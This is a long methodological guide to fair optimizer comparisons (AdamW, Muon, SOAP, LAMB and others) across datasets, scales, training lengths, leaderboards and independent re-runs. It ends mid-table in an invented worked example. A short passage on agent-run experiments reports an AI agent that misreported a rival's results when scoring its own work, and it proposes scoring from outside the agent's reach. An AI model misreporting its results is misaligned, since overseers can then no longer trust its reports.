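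An experimenter can avoid this by giving both optimizers the same amount of time and adjusting the number of steps. In *AdamW or Muon?*, lucaslingle shortened the Muon runs this way so that both optimizers finished their learning-rate schedules at the same time. If a Muon step takes 1.07 times as long as an AdamW step, 10,000 AdamW steps take as long as about 9,350 Muon steps, so the Muon learning rate should reach its final value at step 9,350. Stopping a 10,000-step Muon run early would compare a finished AdamW run with a Muon run whose learning rate is still too high.

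## Testing the lead on other datasets, model sizes and training lengths

Even a gain that comes from the update rule may exist only on the workload where the experimenter measured it. To measure this interaction, the term $W$ in the sum above, the investigator has to train models with both optimizers on other datasets, at other model sizes and for other lengths of time.

### When each optimizer wins on a different dataset

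Two optimizers interact with the dataset if the advantage of one over the other depends on the dataset. The table shows an example from Gorishniy and colleagues' benchmark of 17 datasets, with a plain network's prediction error averaged over ten seeds.

| Dataset | AdamW | Muon | Muon's error compared with AdamW's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.1380 | 0.1396 | 1.2% higher |
| Weather | 1.5242 | 1.5050 | 1.3% lower |
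| Average of the percentages | | | 0.05% lower |

The average alone makes the optimizers look equally good, although each leads by more than 1% on one dataset. Averaging the raw errors instead would give Muon a lead of 1.1%, because the errors on Weather are about ten times larger and largely determine the average.

To test for an interaction, the investigator compares the two advantages, $d_1$ and $d_2$:

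$$d_1-d_2 \quad\text{with standard error}\quad \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2}$$

Here the difference is 2.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5, so Muon's advantage almost certainly differs between the datasets. That doesn't prove that the order reverses. Muon's lead on Weather is nearly 12 standard errors, but AdamW's lead on Diamond is only 2.4 standard errors (p-value about 0.03). Among 17 datasets, about one such result would occur by chance even if the optimizers were equally good on all of them.

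Rerunning the Diamond comparison with new seeds would show whether AdamW's lead there is luck. Testing similar workloads also helps. Gorishniy and colleagues trained four stronger types of network on Diamond, and Muon had a lower average error than AdamW with all four, so AdamW's lead is either luck or limited to the plain network. If it recurred with new seeds, it would be a real but narrow lead, useful to people who train that network on that kind of data.

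Harari, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Adam*, found a clearer reversal with networks that predict the energy of groups of atoms. When they trained on energies alone, Muon had a lower error than AdamW on a solid acid (3.30 against 5.16) but a higher error on liquid water (5.37 against 3.21). With five seeds per optimizer, both differences are more than five standard errors. SOAP beat AdamW on both materials. But they used a different network for each material, so either the network or the material could have caused Muon's reversal. Training both networks on both materials would separate the two effects.

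#### How far a lead varies between datasets

With many datasets, the investigator can estimate how much the true advantage varies. For $K$ datasets and $n$ seeds, if $\omega$ is the standard deviation of the true advantage across datasets and $\sigma$ is the run-to-run noise, the average advantage has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac1K\left(\omega^2+\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\right)}$$

Extra seeds shrink only the second term. In Gorishniy and colleagues' results for the plain network, Muon's gain over AdamW, measured as the percentage change in each dataset's score, averages 0.32%, with a standard deviation of 0.88 percentage points across datasets. Removing the part due to seeds leaves an $\omega$ of roughly 0.7, more than twice the average gain. If the true gains are roughly normally distributed, Muon would do worse than AdamW on about a third of similar new datasets. Muon's average score was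 worse on five of the benchmark's 17 datasets, though most of those differences are within the noise.

### AlgoPerf's nine workloads

AlgoPerf tests a much wider range of tasks. The table shows how long three entries took to reach each target, as a share of the time budget. It also shows the fastest of all 13 entries.

| Workload | Schedule-Free AdamW (corrected, PyTorch) | Muon (PyTorch) | AdEMAMix | Fastest entry |
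|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click prediction | 0.56 | 0.53 | missed | Muon, 0.53 |
| MRI | 0.27 | missed | 0.44 | Schedule-Free, 0.27 |
| Language modelling | missed | 0.32 | 0.27 | AdEMAMix and uncorrected Schedule-Free (JAX), 0.27 |
| Images (ResNet-50) | missed | missed | missed | none |
| Images (vision transformer) | missed | missed | missed | NAdamW, 0.75 |
| Speech (Conformer) | 0.85 | missed | missed | AdEMAMix with long warmup, 0.75 |
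| Speech (DeepSpeech) | 0.76 | missed | missed | Uncorrected Schedule-Free (PyTorch), 0.73 |
| Molecules | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.29 | Muon, 0.11 |
| Translation | 0.43 | 0.59 | missed | Schedule-Free, 0.43 |

The winner, the corrected Schedule-Free AdamW, reached six of the nine targets and was fastest on two. No entry reached the ResNet-50 target. The winner also missed the language-modelling target, which 11 of the 13 entries reached, so its first place is a poor guide for someone training a language model. Muon was 3.4 times as fast as the winner on the molecule task but took 1.4 times as long on the translation task.

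#### What happens when the targets are easier

AlgoPerf gives a near miss the same score as a complete failure. To see how much this matters, Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 10% easier. AdEMAMix then reached seven targets instead of three and rose from twelfth to second. The JAX version of the corrected Schedule-Free AdamW moved from fifth to first, and the PyTorch version fell from first to third. With targets 12% easier, the PyTorch version of Muon came first.

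These changes don't show that the original ranking was wrong. AdEMAMix ranked second on the easier translation target, which it reached after 14% of its time budget, and twelfth on the original target, which it never reached. It made fast early progress and then stalled, so it suits someone who would accept a translation score of 27.8 instead of 30.8.

Making every target 10% easier also changes some tasks far more than others. The older NAdamW entry needed 5% of its original time to reach the easier click-prediction target and 75% to reach the easier language-modelling target. Part of this difference arises because the click-prediction target is a loss, while the language-modelling target is a perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Raising a perplexity of 22.3 by 10% raises the loss by only 3%. All 13 entries reached the easier click-prediction target within 5% of the budget, so that workload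 now hardly distinguishes between them.

An investigator could avoid this by setting each task's target to the score that a reference run reaches after, say, 80% of its usual time. Reporting the time taken to reach several targets, along with the final score, would show whether an optimizer starts fast, finishes well or both.

### Other test sets and other kinds of model

Testing on new data of the same kind is a smaller change than moving to another task. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet following the original collection procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. They attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to years of tuning on the old test sets. The experiment compared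 image classifiers that were already trained, so it doesn't show that optimizers keep their ranking when the training data or the task changes.

In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) compared seven optimizers on diffusion models, which learn to restore deliberately corrupted data. They tuned each optimizer with 50 or 100 shortened training runs per task, then trained its best configuration in full with three random seeds. Lower values are better throughout the table.

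| Task | Measure | AdamW | Muon | Best optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | Bits per character | 1.815 | 1.813 | MARS-M, 1.807 |
| Small molecules | Perplexity | 2.072 | 2.069 | SOAP, 2.066 |
| News sentences | Perplexity | 68.2 | 61.6 | Muon, 61.6 |
| Photographs of faces | FID | 6.88 | 8.58 | MARS-M, 6.32 |

MARS-M combines Muon with the noise correction of MARS, an extension of AdamW. Muon's lead on news sentences is secure, with a Welch's interval of about 5.0 to 8.2. Its deficit on faces is not secure, because the interval of −0.3 to 3.7 includes zero. Bolatov and colleagues count the deficit as significant because it exceeds two standard errors in a paired test. But with three seeds, two equally good optimizers would exceed that threshold about 18% of the time. Muon's tuning search on faces also covered a narrower range than planned, so unequal tuning could explain part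 of the deficit.

Diffusion training in general isn't what held Muon back on faces, because Muon has done well on another kind of diffusion model. In *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems*, Schaipp (2025) trained a diffusion model on simulated fluid flows, and both Muon and SOAP finished with an 18% lower loss than AdamW.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. On small molecules, Schedule-Free AdamW came last of the seven optimizers in perplexity but first on a measure of how closely the generated molecules resemble real ones. An investigator should therefore choose both the tasks and the measure for each one in advance.

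*Evolution of Optimization Methods* (Zhang et al., 2026) covered more optimizers but fewer tasks. According to Kasimbeg and colleagues, it compared 23 optimizers on two image networks and a language model with 60 million weights. It also examined how sensitive each optimizer was to its learning rate and to the type of network. AlgoPerf's self-tuning rules, which allow only one configuration, are a stricter test of generality.

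### Larger models

A lead can also depend on the size of the model. Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer separately and found that the advantage of matrix-based optimizers over AdamW fell from about 1.4× at 0.1 billion weights to 1.1× at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, lower loss no longer meant better results on ten standard tests, where AdamW averaged 67.15% and Muon 66.98%. The researchers also fitted a curve to 16 runs and predicted from it that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights, but this extrapolates to a model almost six times larger than any they trained.

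Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found no such decline. They trained models of the same shapes as Wen and colleagues', which they count as having 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo were about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at every size. They tuned only the smallest model and used two rules to scale its settings to the larger ones. One, μP, sets each layer's learning rate from its dimensions so that an update changes the layer's output by about the same amount in wide and narrow networks. The other makes weight decay inversely proportional to the network's width.

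A speedup that shrinks as the model grows can be an artifact of poorly scaled settings. Qiu and colleagues found that the speedups quickly disappeared when they left the learning rate and weight decay unchanged for larger models. When they scaled both settings for Muon by a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's speedup at 1.4 billion weights fell below 1.1×.

Small errors in the settings matter so much because loss falls very slowly as compute increases. If loss is proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is the compute, then a speedup of $r$ multiplies the loss by $r^{-\alpha}$. With an $\alpha$ of 0.05, a low estimate that Qiu and colleagues cite, a 1.4× speedup lowers the loss by 1.7% and a 1.1× speedup lowers it by 0.5%. At a loss of 3, these differ by only 0.036 nats. Settings that raise Muon's loss by that much would make a true 1.4× speedup look like 1.1×.

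Wen and colleagues checked their extrapolated settings at 1.2 billion weights, but they ran a full search only for AdamW, so Muon's extrapolated learning rate may have been less accurate. But the two studies also differ in training length. Wen and colleagues measured the 1.1× lead in runs with about 160 tokens per weight, whereas Qiu and colleagues developed their scaling rules at 20 tokens per weight. A full search for Muon at 1.2 billion weights and 160 tokens per weight would show whether poor settings caused the decline.

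Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train a far larger model, Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. This shows that Muon can work at that scale, but estimating the speedup would require a matching AdamW run.

### Longer training

Training length affects the ranking of the matrix-based optimizers. A common reference length is 20 tokens per weight, which DeepMind's Chinchilla study found makes the best use of a given amount of compute. Wen and colleagues found Muon best at one to four times this length, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times. At 16 times, SOAP beat Muon on both models they tested, and even NAdamW beat Muon on the smaller one. They suggest that tracking the typical size of past gradients, which Muon doesn't do, helps SOAP and Kron in long runs.

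*Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports steadier gains. At most training lengths, AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens as Muon and 1.3 to 1.7 times as many as SOAP. SOAP's advantage reached about 1.9× on a model with 51 million weights trained for 128 times the reference length. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that SOAP does especially well in long runs, though a result from such a small model is weak evidence about large ones. ADANA, an optimizer that doesn't use matrix preconditioning, started behind both but caught up with Muon as training lengthened.

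The speedrun's optimizer track covers only short training. At 3,000 steps, an entry has trained on about 1.6 billion tokens, or roughly 13 per weight if the model has 124 million weights. We would expect Muon's strong position there from Wen and colleagues' results, but it doesn't show which optimizer would win with ten times as many tokens.

#### Why only finished runs count

Optimizers' loss curves can cross near the end of a long run, so the early part doesn't reliably show which one will finish ahead. While the learning rate is high, the weights keep jumping around, which raises the loss. When the rate decays, they settle and the loss drops. An optimizer can therefore make good progress during the main part of training that doesn't show in the loss until the decay. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross several times as the learning rate decayed.

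An optimizer can lead midway through training and still finish last. In Bolatov and colleagues' experiment on Wikipedia text, Schedule-Free AdamW had the best score of all seven optimizers at every evaluation from step 7,500 to step 25,500. The other six lowered their learning rates over the last 6,000 steps and all overtook it, leaving it last at 1.919 bits per character against AdamW's 1.815. The same thing happened on small molecules.

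A fair comparison at 15,000 steps therefore needs a separate AdamW run whose learning rate finishes decaying at step 15,000. Using AdamW's score from halfway through a 30,000-step run is fair only if you don't know in advance when training will stop.

### The disagreement over Muon, MARS and AdEMAMix

Semenov and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ranked AdEMAMix and MARS above Muon, while Wen and colleagues ranked Muon above MARS. Both studies were large. Semenov and colleagues trained 2,900 models, using about 30,000 GPU hours. The designs differ in several ways:

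| | Wen and colleagues | Semenov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 130 million to 1.2 billion weights | 124 to 720 million, plus a 520-million-weight mixture of experts |
| Sequence length | 4,096 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Batch size | At least 400,000 tokens | 16,000 to 2 million tokens |
| Settings for longer runs | Retuned or extrapolated | Mostly reused from shorter runs |
| Learning rates for larger models | 0.004 to 0.008 at 520 million | 0.001 to 0.002 at 720 million |
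| AdEMAMix included | No | Yes |

The studies' results conflict less than their rankings suggest. Wen and colleagues didn't test AdEMAMix, so their results can't contradict its first place. Semenov and colleagues tested two versions of Muon. The basic version, which doesn't apply weight decay to the hidden weight matrices, did poorly. D-Muon, which applies it to all the weights, did well in every setting and is the fairer comparison. The direct conflict is over MARS, which beat D-Muon in some of Semenov and colleagues' experiments.

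#### Testing the batch-size explanation

If batch size explained most of the disagreement, as Wen and colleagues argue, MARS should do best with small batches. Semenov and colleagues' own results run the other way:

| Batch size (tokens) | Model (weights) | Result for MARS |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 124 million | Poor |
| 131,000 | 124 million | Better, but behind D-Muon in longer runs |
| 262,000 | 124 million | Second, behind AdEMAMix |
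| 1 million | 720 million | Second, behind AdEMAMix |

MARS improved as the batches grew, and it beat D-Muon at the batch sizes closest to or above Wen and colleagues' range, so small batches do not explain its lead. Small batches do not remove Muon's advantage over AdamW either, because Qiu and colleagues measured their 1.4× speedup with batches of 131,000 tokens.

#### Testing the learning-rate explanation

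The range of learning rates tested is a better explanation. Semenov and colleagues swept the rate from 0.0001 to 0.002 for a model with 124 million weights. D-Muon and SOAP did best at 0.002, the highest rate tried, so their best rates may be higher still. MARS did about equally well across the whole sweep, so it had less to gain from a wider one. The limited range may therefore have hurt D-Muon's results more than MARS's.

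This evidence comes from the small model, so it doesn't show how much D-Muon would gain at 720 million weights. A direct test would be to run D-Muon and MARS at that size with learning rates of 0.004 and 0.008, using a separate learning rate for D-Muon's embeddings.

Reused settings may also explain part of a second conflict, over SOAP. Semenov and colleagues found that AdamW caught up with SOAP in longer training and overtook it at 720 million weights, whereas Wen and colleagues found that SOAP's advantage grew. Semenov and colleagues had tuned their optimizers on shorter runs, and those settings may not have suited longer training. When they retuned for a longer run at 124 million weights, SOAP and D-Muon moved closer to AdEMAMix.

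### Choosing workloads and checking the ranking

The experimenter should choose workloads that match the claim and write them down before running the comparison, because choosing them afterwards makes it possible to keep only the datasets where the new optimizer won. Testing a claim about language models takes several model sizes and training lengths but no image classifiers. If the claim covers neural networks in general, the tasks should be as varied as AlgoPerf's. It takes at least three sizes to see whether a speedup shrinks steadily as models grow, and each size needs its own tuning or a scaling rule that the experimenter has checked for both optimizers.

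The results should include every workload on the list, with an interval for each and any failures marked. An average can follow, but readers need the separate results to find the workload most like their own.

The experimenter should then remove one workload at a time and recalculate the ranking, which takes no new training. On AlgoPerf, the corrected Schedule-Free AdamW in PyTorch stays in first place unless one of the two speech tasks, DeepSpeech or Conformer, is removed. Without DeepSpeech, its score falls from 0.57 to 0.52, while the AdEMAMix entry that behaved much like AdamW rises from 0.52 to 0.58 and takes the lead. Only two entries, both versions of Schedule-Free AdamW in PyTorch, reached the DeepSpeech target. Without Conformer, the corrected version also falls to 0.52, and the uncorrected PyTorch version, which missed the Conformer target, takes the lead with 0.53.

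Removing one dataset can also nearly eliminate a lead without changing the order. On Gorishniy and colleagues' 17 datasets, AdamW with averaged weights improves on ordinary AdamW by an average of 0.60%, and Muon improves on it by 0.32%, again measured in each dataset's own score. Without the house-price dataset Sberbank Housing, the improvements are 0.48% and 0.44%. Muon's error on that dataset had a standard deviation of 5.5% between seeds, so even its ten-seed average is imprecise. Muon scored better than AdamW with averaged weights on 11 of the 17 datasets, despite its smaller average improvement. The investigator should run more seeds on Sberbank Housing before drawing any conclusion from the difference in averages.

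## Having the result re-run independently

A lead can pass every check so far and still be wrong, because the same people ran all the checks with the same code, data and assumptions, so someone else has to repeat the comparison. How much the repeat can reveal depends on how much of the original experiment it reuses.

### Four kinds of re-run

Suppose a new optimizer leads the baseline by 0.020 in loss. Of this, 0.005 comes from a lucky seed, 0.005 from a bug that slows the baseline's training, and 0.006 from faulty scoring code. The remaining 0.004 is the true effect. The table shows the average lead each kind of re-run would produce.

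| Re-run | Lead found | Problems it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Same code, same seed | 0.020 | Missing files, unreported settings, misreported numbers |
| Same code, new seeds | 0.015 | Lucky seeds, selection of the best run |
| New training code written from the description, same scoring code | 0.010 | Bugs in the original training code |
| Different team with its own data pipeline and evaluator | 0.004 | Errors in data preparation and scoring |

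The last row applies only if the new team's data don't change the true effect. They often do, and then a smaller lead may mean only that the optimizer suits the original data better.

Repeating a run with the same seed checks whether the re-run uses the published setup. On the same hardware and software, the loss should match the original almost exactly, so even a small mismatch means that something in the setup differs.

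A bug in the shared code remains when the code is re-run, whether with old or new seeds. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes one in the main nanoGPT speedrun, where the compiled training program had been silently ignoring a setting called window_size. Human contributors missed this for months while running and editing the code to set new records. An AI agent system called Station found it.

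### The retest of LAMB

An independent retest overturned a well-known claim about LAMB, an optimizer that Yang You and colleagues introduced in 2019 for training with very large batches. LAMB computes Adam's update with weight decay, $u$, and then rescales it separately for each layer $l$:

$$\theta^{(l)} \leftarrow \theta^{(l)}-\eta\,\frac{\lVert\theta^{(l)}\rVert}{\lVert u^{(l)}\rVert}\,u^{(l)}$$

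LAMB scales each layer's update so that every layer moves by the same fraction of its own size. Yang You and colleagues used LAMB to train BERT and claimed that Adam couldn't match it at batch sizes above 16,384.

In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021) retuned Adam for the same task, searching over the learning rate, $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$, the weight decay and the shape of the warmup. They separately tuned BERT's two training phases, the first with short text sequences and the second with long ones. Thirty trials per phase were enough, except for the second phase at the largest batch size, which took 130.

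They also found two faults in the Adam baseline's code, which came from the official BERT release. It left out Adam's correction for averages that start at zero. Without the correction, the update at step $t$ is too large by a factor of

$$\frac{1-\beta_1^t}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

With the usual values of 0.9 and 0.999, this is 3.2 at the first step, peaks at 6.6 around step 12 and is still 1.3 at step 1,000. The other fault was that the code started counting the learning-rate decay during warmup, so the rate dropped suddenly when warmup ended. With a linear decay over 14,063 steps counted from step 0, the rate drops by 22% at the end of a 3,125-step warmup. Nado and colleagues found this schedule in more than 3,000 copies of the code on GitHub, so even separate teams could have repeated the mistake.

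The table gives F1 scores on a question-answering test after fine-tuning, where higher is better.

| Batch size | Steps | LAMB | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 15,625 | 91.48 | 91.58 |
| 65,536, then 32,768 | 8,599 | 90.58 | 91.04 |
| 65,536 | 7,818 | not reported | 90.46 |

These results refute the claim that Adam can't keep up with LAMB, but they don't show that Adam is better. The LAMB scores came from the original paper, and nobody gave LAMB a new search of the same size. Nado and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning six times from a single pretrained model at each batch size, which doesn't measure the noise between pretraining runs. The lead of 0.10 in the first row could therefore be luck. They also changed the tuning and fixed both faults together, so we don't know how much each change contributed to Adam's improvement. Adam may have had room to improve further, since at the smaller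 batch size its best $\beta_2$ in the first phase was 0.9893, close to the search limit of 0.99.

Nado and colleagues also tested LARS, a related optimizer that adds layer-by-layer scaling to momentum. This time they wrote their own training program for ResNet-50. They first ran the published LARS code 50 times, and 35 of those runs reached the target accuracy of 75.9%. Nesterov momentum reached it in 34 of 50 runs with the same number of steps.

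Matching LARS took several rounds of tuning, starting with a search of 251 trials, and required details that papers often leave out. For example, the LARS code didn't apply its weight penalty to biases or batch normalization parameters. When Nado and colleagues applied the penalty to all weights in their own program, the median accuracy fell below the target. They knew about this detail only because the LARS code was public.

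### One optimizer in two frameworks

AlgoPerf has a current example of how much the implementation can matter. Its corrected Schedule-Free AdamW came first in PyTorch, with a score of 0.5679, and fifth in JAX, with 0.4405, using the same main hyperparameters. The two versions also reached different targets. The table gives the time each version needed as a share of the budget.

| Workload | PyTorch | JAX | PyTorch's time per step (JAX = 1) |
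|---|---|---|---|
| Click prediction | 0.56 | 0.61 | 1.0 |
| MRI | 0.27 | 0.45 | different batch sizes |
| Molecules | 0.37 | 0.32 | 1.1 |
| Speech (DeepSpeech) | 0.76 | missed | 0.2 |
| Speech (Conformer) | 0.85 | missed | different batch sizes |
| Translation | 0.43 | missed | 1.1 |
| Language modelling | missed | 0.32 | different batch sizes |
| Images (vision transformer) | missed | 0.88 | 1.7 |
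| Images (ResNet-50) | missed | missed | 2.4 |

Kasimbeg and colleagues attribute the difference to how fast each workload runs in the two frameworks. The DeepSpeech result fits this explanation. The PyTorch version used 76% of the budget, and JAX steps take over five times as long, so the JAX version would have needed about four times the budget. JAX is slow on this task partly because the organisers had switched off a faster routine that calculated gradients incorrectly. Leaving it on would have repeated the error in every JAX re-run.

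But speed doesn't explain the translation result. Steps take about equally long in both frameworks, and the JAX version missed the target even with more than twice the time the PyTorch version needed.

It doesn't explain the vision transformer result either. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made the target 10% easier, the JAX version reached it in 27% of the budget. The PyTorch version took 1.7 times as long per step, so it should have needed about 46%, but it missed the easier target too. Something else must differ, perhaps in the code of the optimizer or the network. To find it, an investigator could load the same initial weights and the same batch in both frameworks, then compare the loss, the gradients and the updated weights. The first of these to differ by more than rounding error would help locate the cause.

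Someone who tested only the PyTorch version would have concluded that Schedule-Free AdamW works for speech and translation but not for language modelling, while someone who tested only the JAX version would have concluded the opposite. Of the eight targets that at least one version reached, both reached only three. A result from a single framework is therefore about one implementation, and a claim about the update rule needs support from a second one.

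### How public leaderboards verify entries

Many leaderboards start with logs that the entrants submit. The main nanoGPT speedrun links its records to their logs, and of the first 41 records listed in the Modded-NanoGPT repository, only the one that introduced Muon has no log. Other people can use the logs to check the loss curve and the statistics, but not to find runs that the entrant left out.

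The rules of MLPerf, a benchmark for training speed, once allowed such omissions. Nado and colleagues report that entrants submitted five runs, only four of which had to reach the target, and could try as many sets of five as they liked. The LARS code reached the target in 70% of runs, so one set of five would qualify 53% of the time, and at least one of three sets would qualify 90% of the time.

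#### Re-timing old records

Organisers may also re-time an old record when the rules or the software change. The speedrun's record 21 originally took 2.933 minutes. It took 2.997 minutes under new timing rules and 3.014 with a newer version of PyTorch. The next three records, at 2.990, 2.979 and 2.966 minutes, were faster than the final re-timed figure but slower than the original. Re-timing added almost five seconds in all, while the May 2026 entry that djdumpling describes beat the previous record by 0.6 seconds. A margin that small shows a real improvement only if both programs run on the same machine with the same software.

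The re-timing of record 21 probably also led to the closest the contest has come to withdrawing a record. Entrants normally have to show statistically that their loss reaches 3.28, but the rules waive this for entries that only make the code faster. The holder of record 24 tested anyway and found that records 23 and 24 averaged 3.281, slightly above the target. Records 22 and 25 very likely did too.

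Jordan, who runs the contest, suspected the cause was a change made while re-timing record 21 that had altered how the program rounds numbers in the last layer. Strictly, all four records were invalid, but Jordan let them stand because the entrants probably hadn't caused the problem and could easily fix it. At the noise level measured earlier, a tester needs about 17 runs for an 80% chance of detecting an excess of 0.001, so one confirmation run would not have been enough.

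#### Re-runs by the organisers

It's safer for organisers to run the entries themselves, but this takes compute. Mintlify's guide to Parameter Golf states that OpenAI would verify all top entries over time, but would not automatically verify every submission. Running the invalid entries again with the same scoring code would have reproduced their scores, so verifying them also meant reading the code.

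Re-runs also need careful rules. vineeth98 runs a smaller contest, a speedrun for LoRA, which is a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. vineeth98 re-runs each record three times with new seeds on identical hardware and publishes the average time. Each version of the code gets only one such check, so entrants can't keep resubmitting it until they get a fast average.

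In one check, two runs took about 525 seconds and the third took 953 because of a slow disk. The organiser first decided to drop any run that took more than 1.5 times the median. A commenter objected that removing only slow runs makes the average too low, and that two slow runs out of three would raise the median and go undetected. The organiser abandoned the rule and began loading the model and data before starting the clock.

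Times still vary by 2–5%. If the standard deviation is 5%, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of 4%, or about 21 seconds for a 525-second run. The commenter suggested ranking entries within about 20 seconds as ties, but two equally fast programs would differ by more than that about a third of the time. To tie them 95% of the time, the band would have to be about 42 seconds.

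### Results produced by AI agents

When an AI agent reports that an idea works, the evidence is usually one program that the agent wrote. Rerunning it tests only that program, so testing the idea requires new ones. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *The Implementation Lottery*. They kept the written description of each idea fixed and had AI agents implement it many times. The ideas were ways to improve a classifier on spreadsheet-like data, such as a rule for stopping training early. The agents made a total of 3,048 attempts on 31 tasks.

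In the largest round, programs judged faithful to the same description typically differed by about one percentage point in accuracy (standard deviations of 1.17 and 0.98 for two ways of running the agents). Of the programs that ran fully, 69–83% had the same accuracy with all three seeds. Some of the spread came from small test sets. In one typical case, twelve programs scored between 86.25% and 87.50%, a difference of two test items out of 160. But programs that did well on one part of the data also tended to do well on another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.68), so many of the differences were real.

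Ning and colleagues then picked the best program on one set of data and compared it on another with new implementations of the same idea:

| Way of running the agents | Gain of the selected program | Gain of new implementations | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few model calls allowed | 0.48 points | 0.10 points | 0.38 (0.08 to 0.82) |
| Longer free session | 0.80 points | 0.35 points | 0.45 (0.05 to 1.12) |

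The median differences were only 0.03 and 0.02 points, so a few tasks account for most of the average differences. These figures also include a penalty for programs that crashed or didn't follow the description. Among faithful programs, the difference for the longer sessions was 0.33, and it fell to 0.01 without one task.

None of these tasks compared optimizers, and neural networks usually vary more between seeds, so the sizes don't carry over. But the same formula applies. If implementations have a standard deviation of $\sigma_M$ and seeds one of $\sigma$, the average over $J$ programs with $K$ seeds each has a variance of

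$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma^2}{JK}$$

If $\sigma_M$ is 0.004 and $\sigma$ is 0.002, running one program with ten seeds gives a standard error of 0.0040. Running five programs with two seeds each takes the same number of training runs and gives a standard error of 0.0019, but someone has to write four more programs.

#### Failed attempts and outside scoring

Readers also need to know how often the agents failed. METR counted 77 records in the main speedrun up to March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of them credit both an AI agent and a human. METR considers all four real improvements, but points out that the history doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them.

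Publishing every run solves part of this problem, and Prime Intellect did so for its roughly 10,000 runs on the optimizer track. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers a later set of 153 autonomous runs. The best validated result was Claude Fable 5's 2,726 steps, compared with a human record of 2,600. The main table lists only the best result for each model and agent program, so it doesn't show what a typical run achieves.

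The agents shouldn't score their own results. The instructions in *Leaderboard* tell each agent to confirm its own loss and statistical significance, then add a row to the results file. An agent that misreads a log can then enter its mistake into the official record. One of Prime Intellect's agents made this kind of mistake when it wrongly reported that its rival had repeated no seeds.

An agent can submit its training program to a scorer outside its reach instead of reporting a score itself. The scorer runs the program with seeds the agent didn't choose, tests the trained model on data whose answers the agent can't read, and records every submission. The agent then can't edit the scoring code, leave out bad runs or misreport the result. The scorer can still have a bug, and the best of many submissions still needs a fresh run.

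### What to publish for a re-run

A good package lets a stranger repeat the original result before changing anything.

| Contents | Why the re-run needs it |
|---|---|
| Code for both optimizers, the network and the scoring | A written description leaves out details |
| Software versions, ideally in a container that installs them | A newer PyTorch version changed record 21's time by a second |
| Type and number of GPUs | They affect speed, rounding and sometimes data order |
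| Data files with fingerprints | The same dataset name can refer to different versions |
| All settings, including defaults and which weights each optimizer updates | A hidden default can decide the result |
| Seeds, and logs of every run including failures | They reveal selection |
| Search ranges and number of trials for each optimizer | They reveal unequal tuning |
| A trained checkpoint and its score | It separates scoring errors from training errors |

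The *rig training logs*, a public collection covering 342 language-model training runs, include a warning that a seed doesn't identify a run on its own and that hardware is part of the result. The logs record the loss and learning rate at every step, so someone whose re-run ends at a different loss can find the step where the two runs separated. A difference at step 1 suggests different initial weights or data, while one that appears when warmup ends suggests a different schedule.

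### When a re-run fails

A re-run can fail because the original lead was an artifact or because the paper left out a detail. Nado and colleagues found an extreme case of the second when they trained ResNet-50 with LAMB. Accuracy was 27.3% when LAMB updated all the weights and 76.3% when Adam handled the biases and batch normalization parameters. The original LAMB paper doesn't specify whether LAMB should update every weight, so two careful teams could follow it and get very different results.

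Noise can also make a re-run fail. Suppose the original lead was 0.010 with a standard error of 0.004, and the re-run finds 0.004 with the same standard error. The new lead isn't significant, but that doesn't mean the two results conflict. The proper test compares the leads with each other:

$$\frac{L_1-L_2}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2}}=\frac{0.006}{0.0057}\approx 1.1$$

A difference of 1.1 standard errors could easily be due to chance. Even if the true lead were 0.010, a re-run of this size would miss significance about 30% of the time. The re-run's 95% interval, from −0.004 to 0.012, includes both zero and the original lead, so the result is consistent with either. With 16 times as many runs, the standard error would be 0.001, and a measured lead of 0.001 would rule out a true lead of 0.010 under the re-run's conditions.

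To find out why a lead disappeared, the second team should first reproduce it with the original code, as Nado and colleagues did with LARS. The team can then replace one part at a time, such as the scoring code, the data pipeline or the optimizer, until the lead disappears. If a new evaluator removes the lead, both evaluators should score the same checkpoint. If the team can't reproduce the lead even with the original code and seed, the package is incomplete or the reported number is wrong, and the lead remains unconfirmed until the original authors explain the mismatch.

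## A surprising score investigated from start to finish

This case, including its datasets and numbers, is invented. A developer reports that a new optimizer reached 96.4% test accuracy on an image dataset, against 94.9% for AdamW. The dataset has ten classes and 10,000 test images. The 1.5-point gap compares one run from each optimizer, both training the same network for 100 epochs. The developer used a validation set to pick the new optimizer's run as the best of 50 tuning trials. AdamW ran once, with settings from an older paper.

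The investigator knows from earlier work that this network's accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. If two optimizers were equally good, single runs of each would differ by more than 0.55 points only one time in 20, so luck alone can't explain the gap. The investigator decides to stop once the remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance. The claim would then lack support, but the optimizers might still not be equal.

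| After this check | New optimizer | AdamW | Gap | New training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
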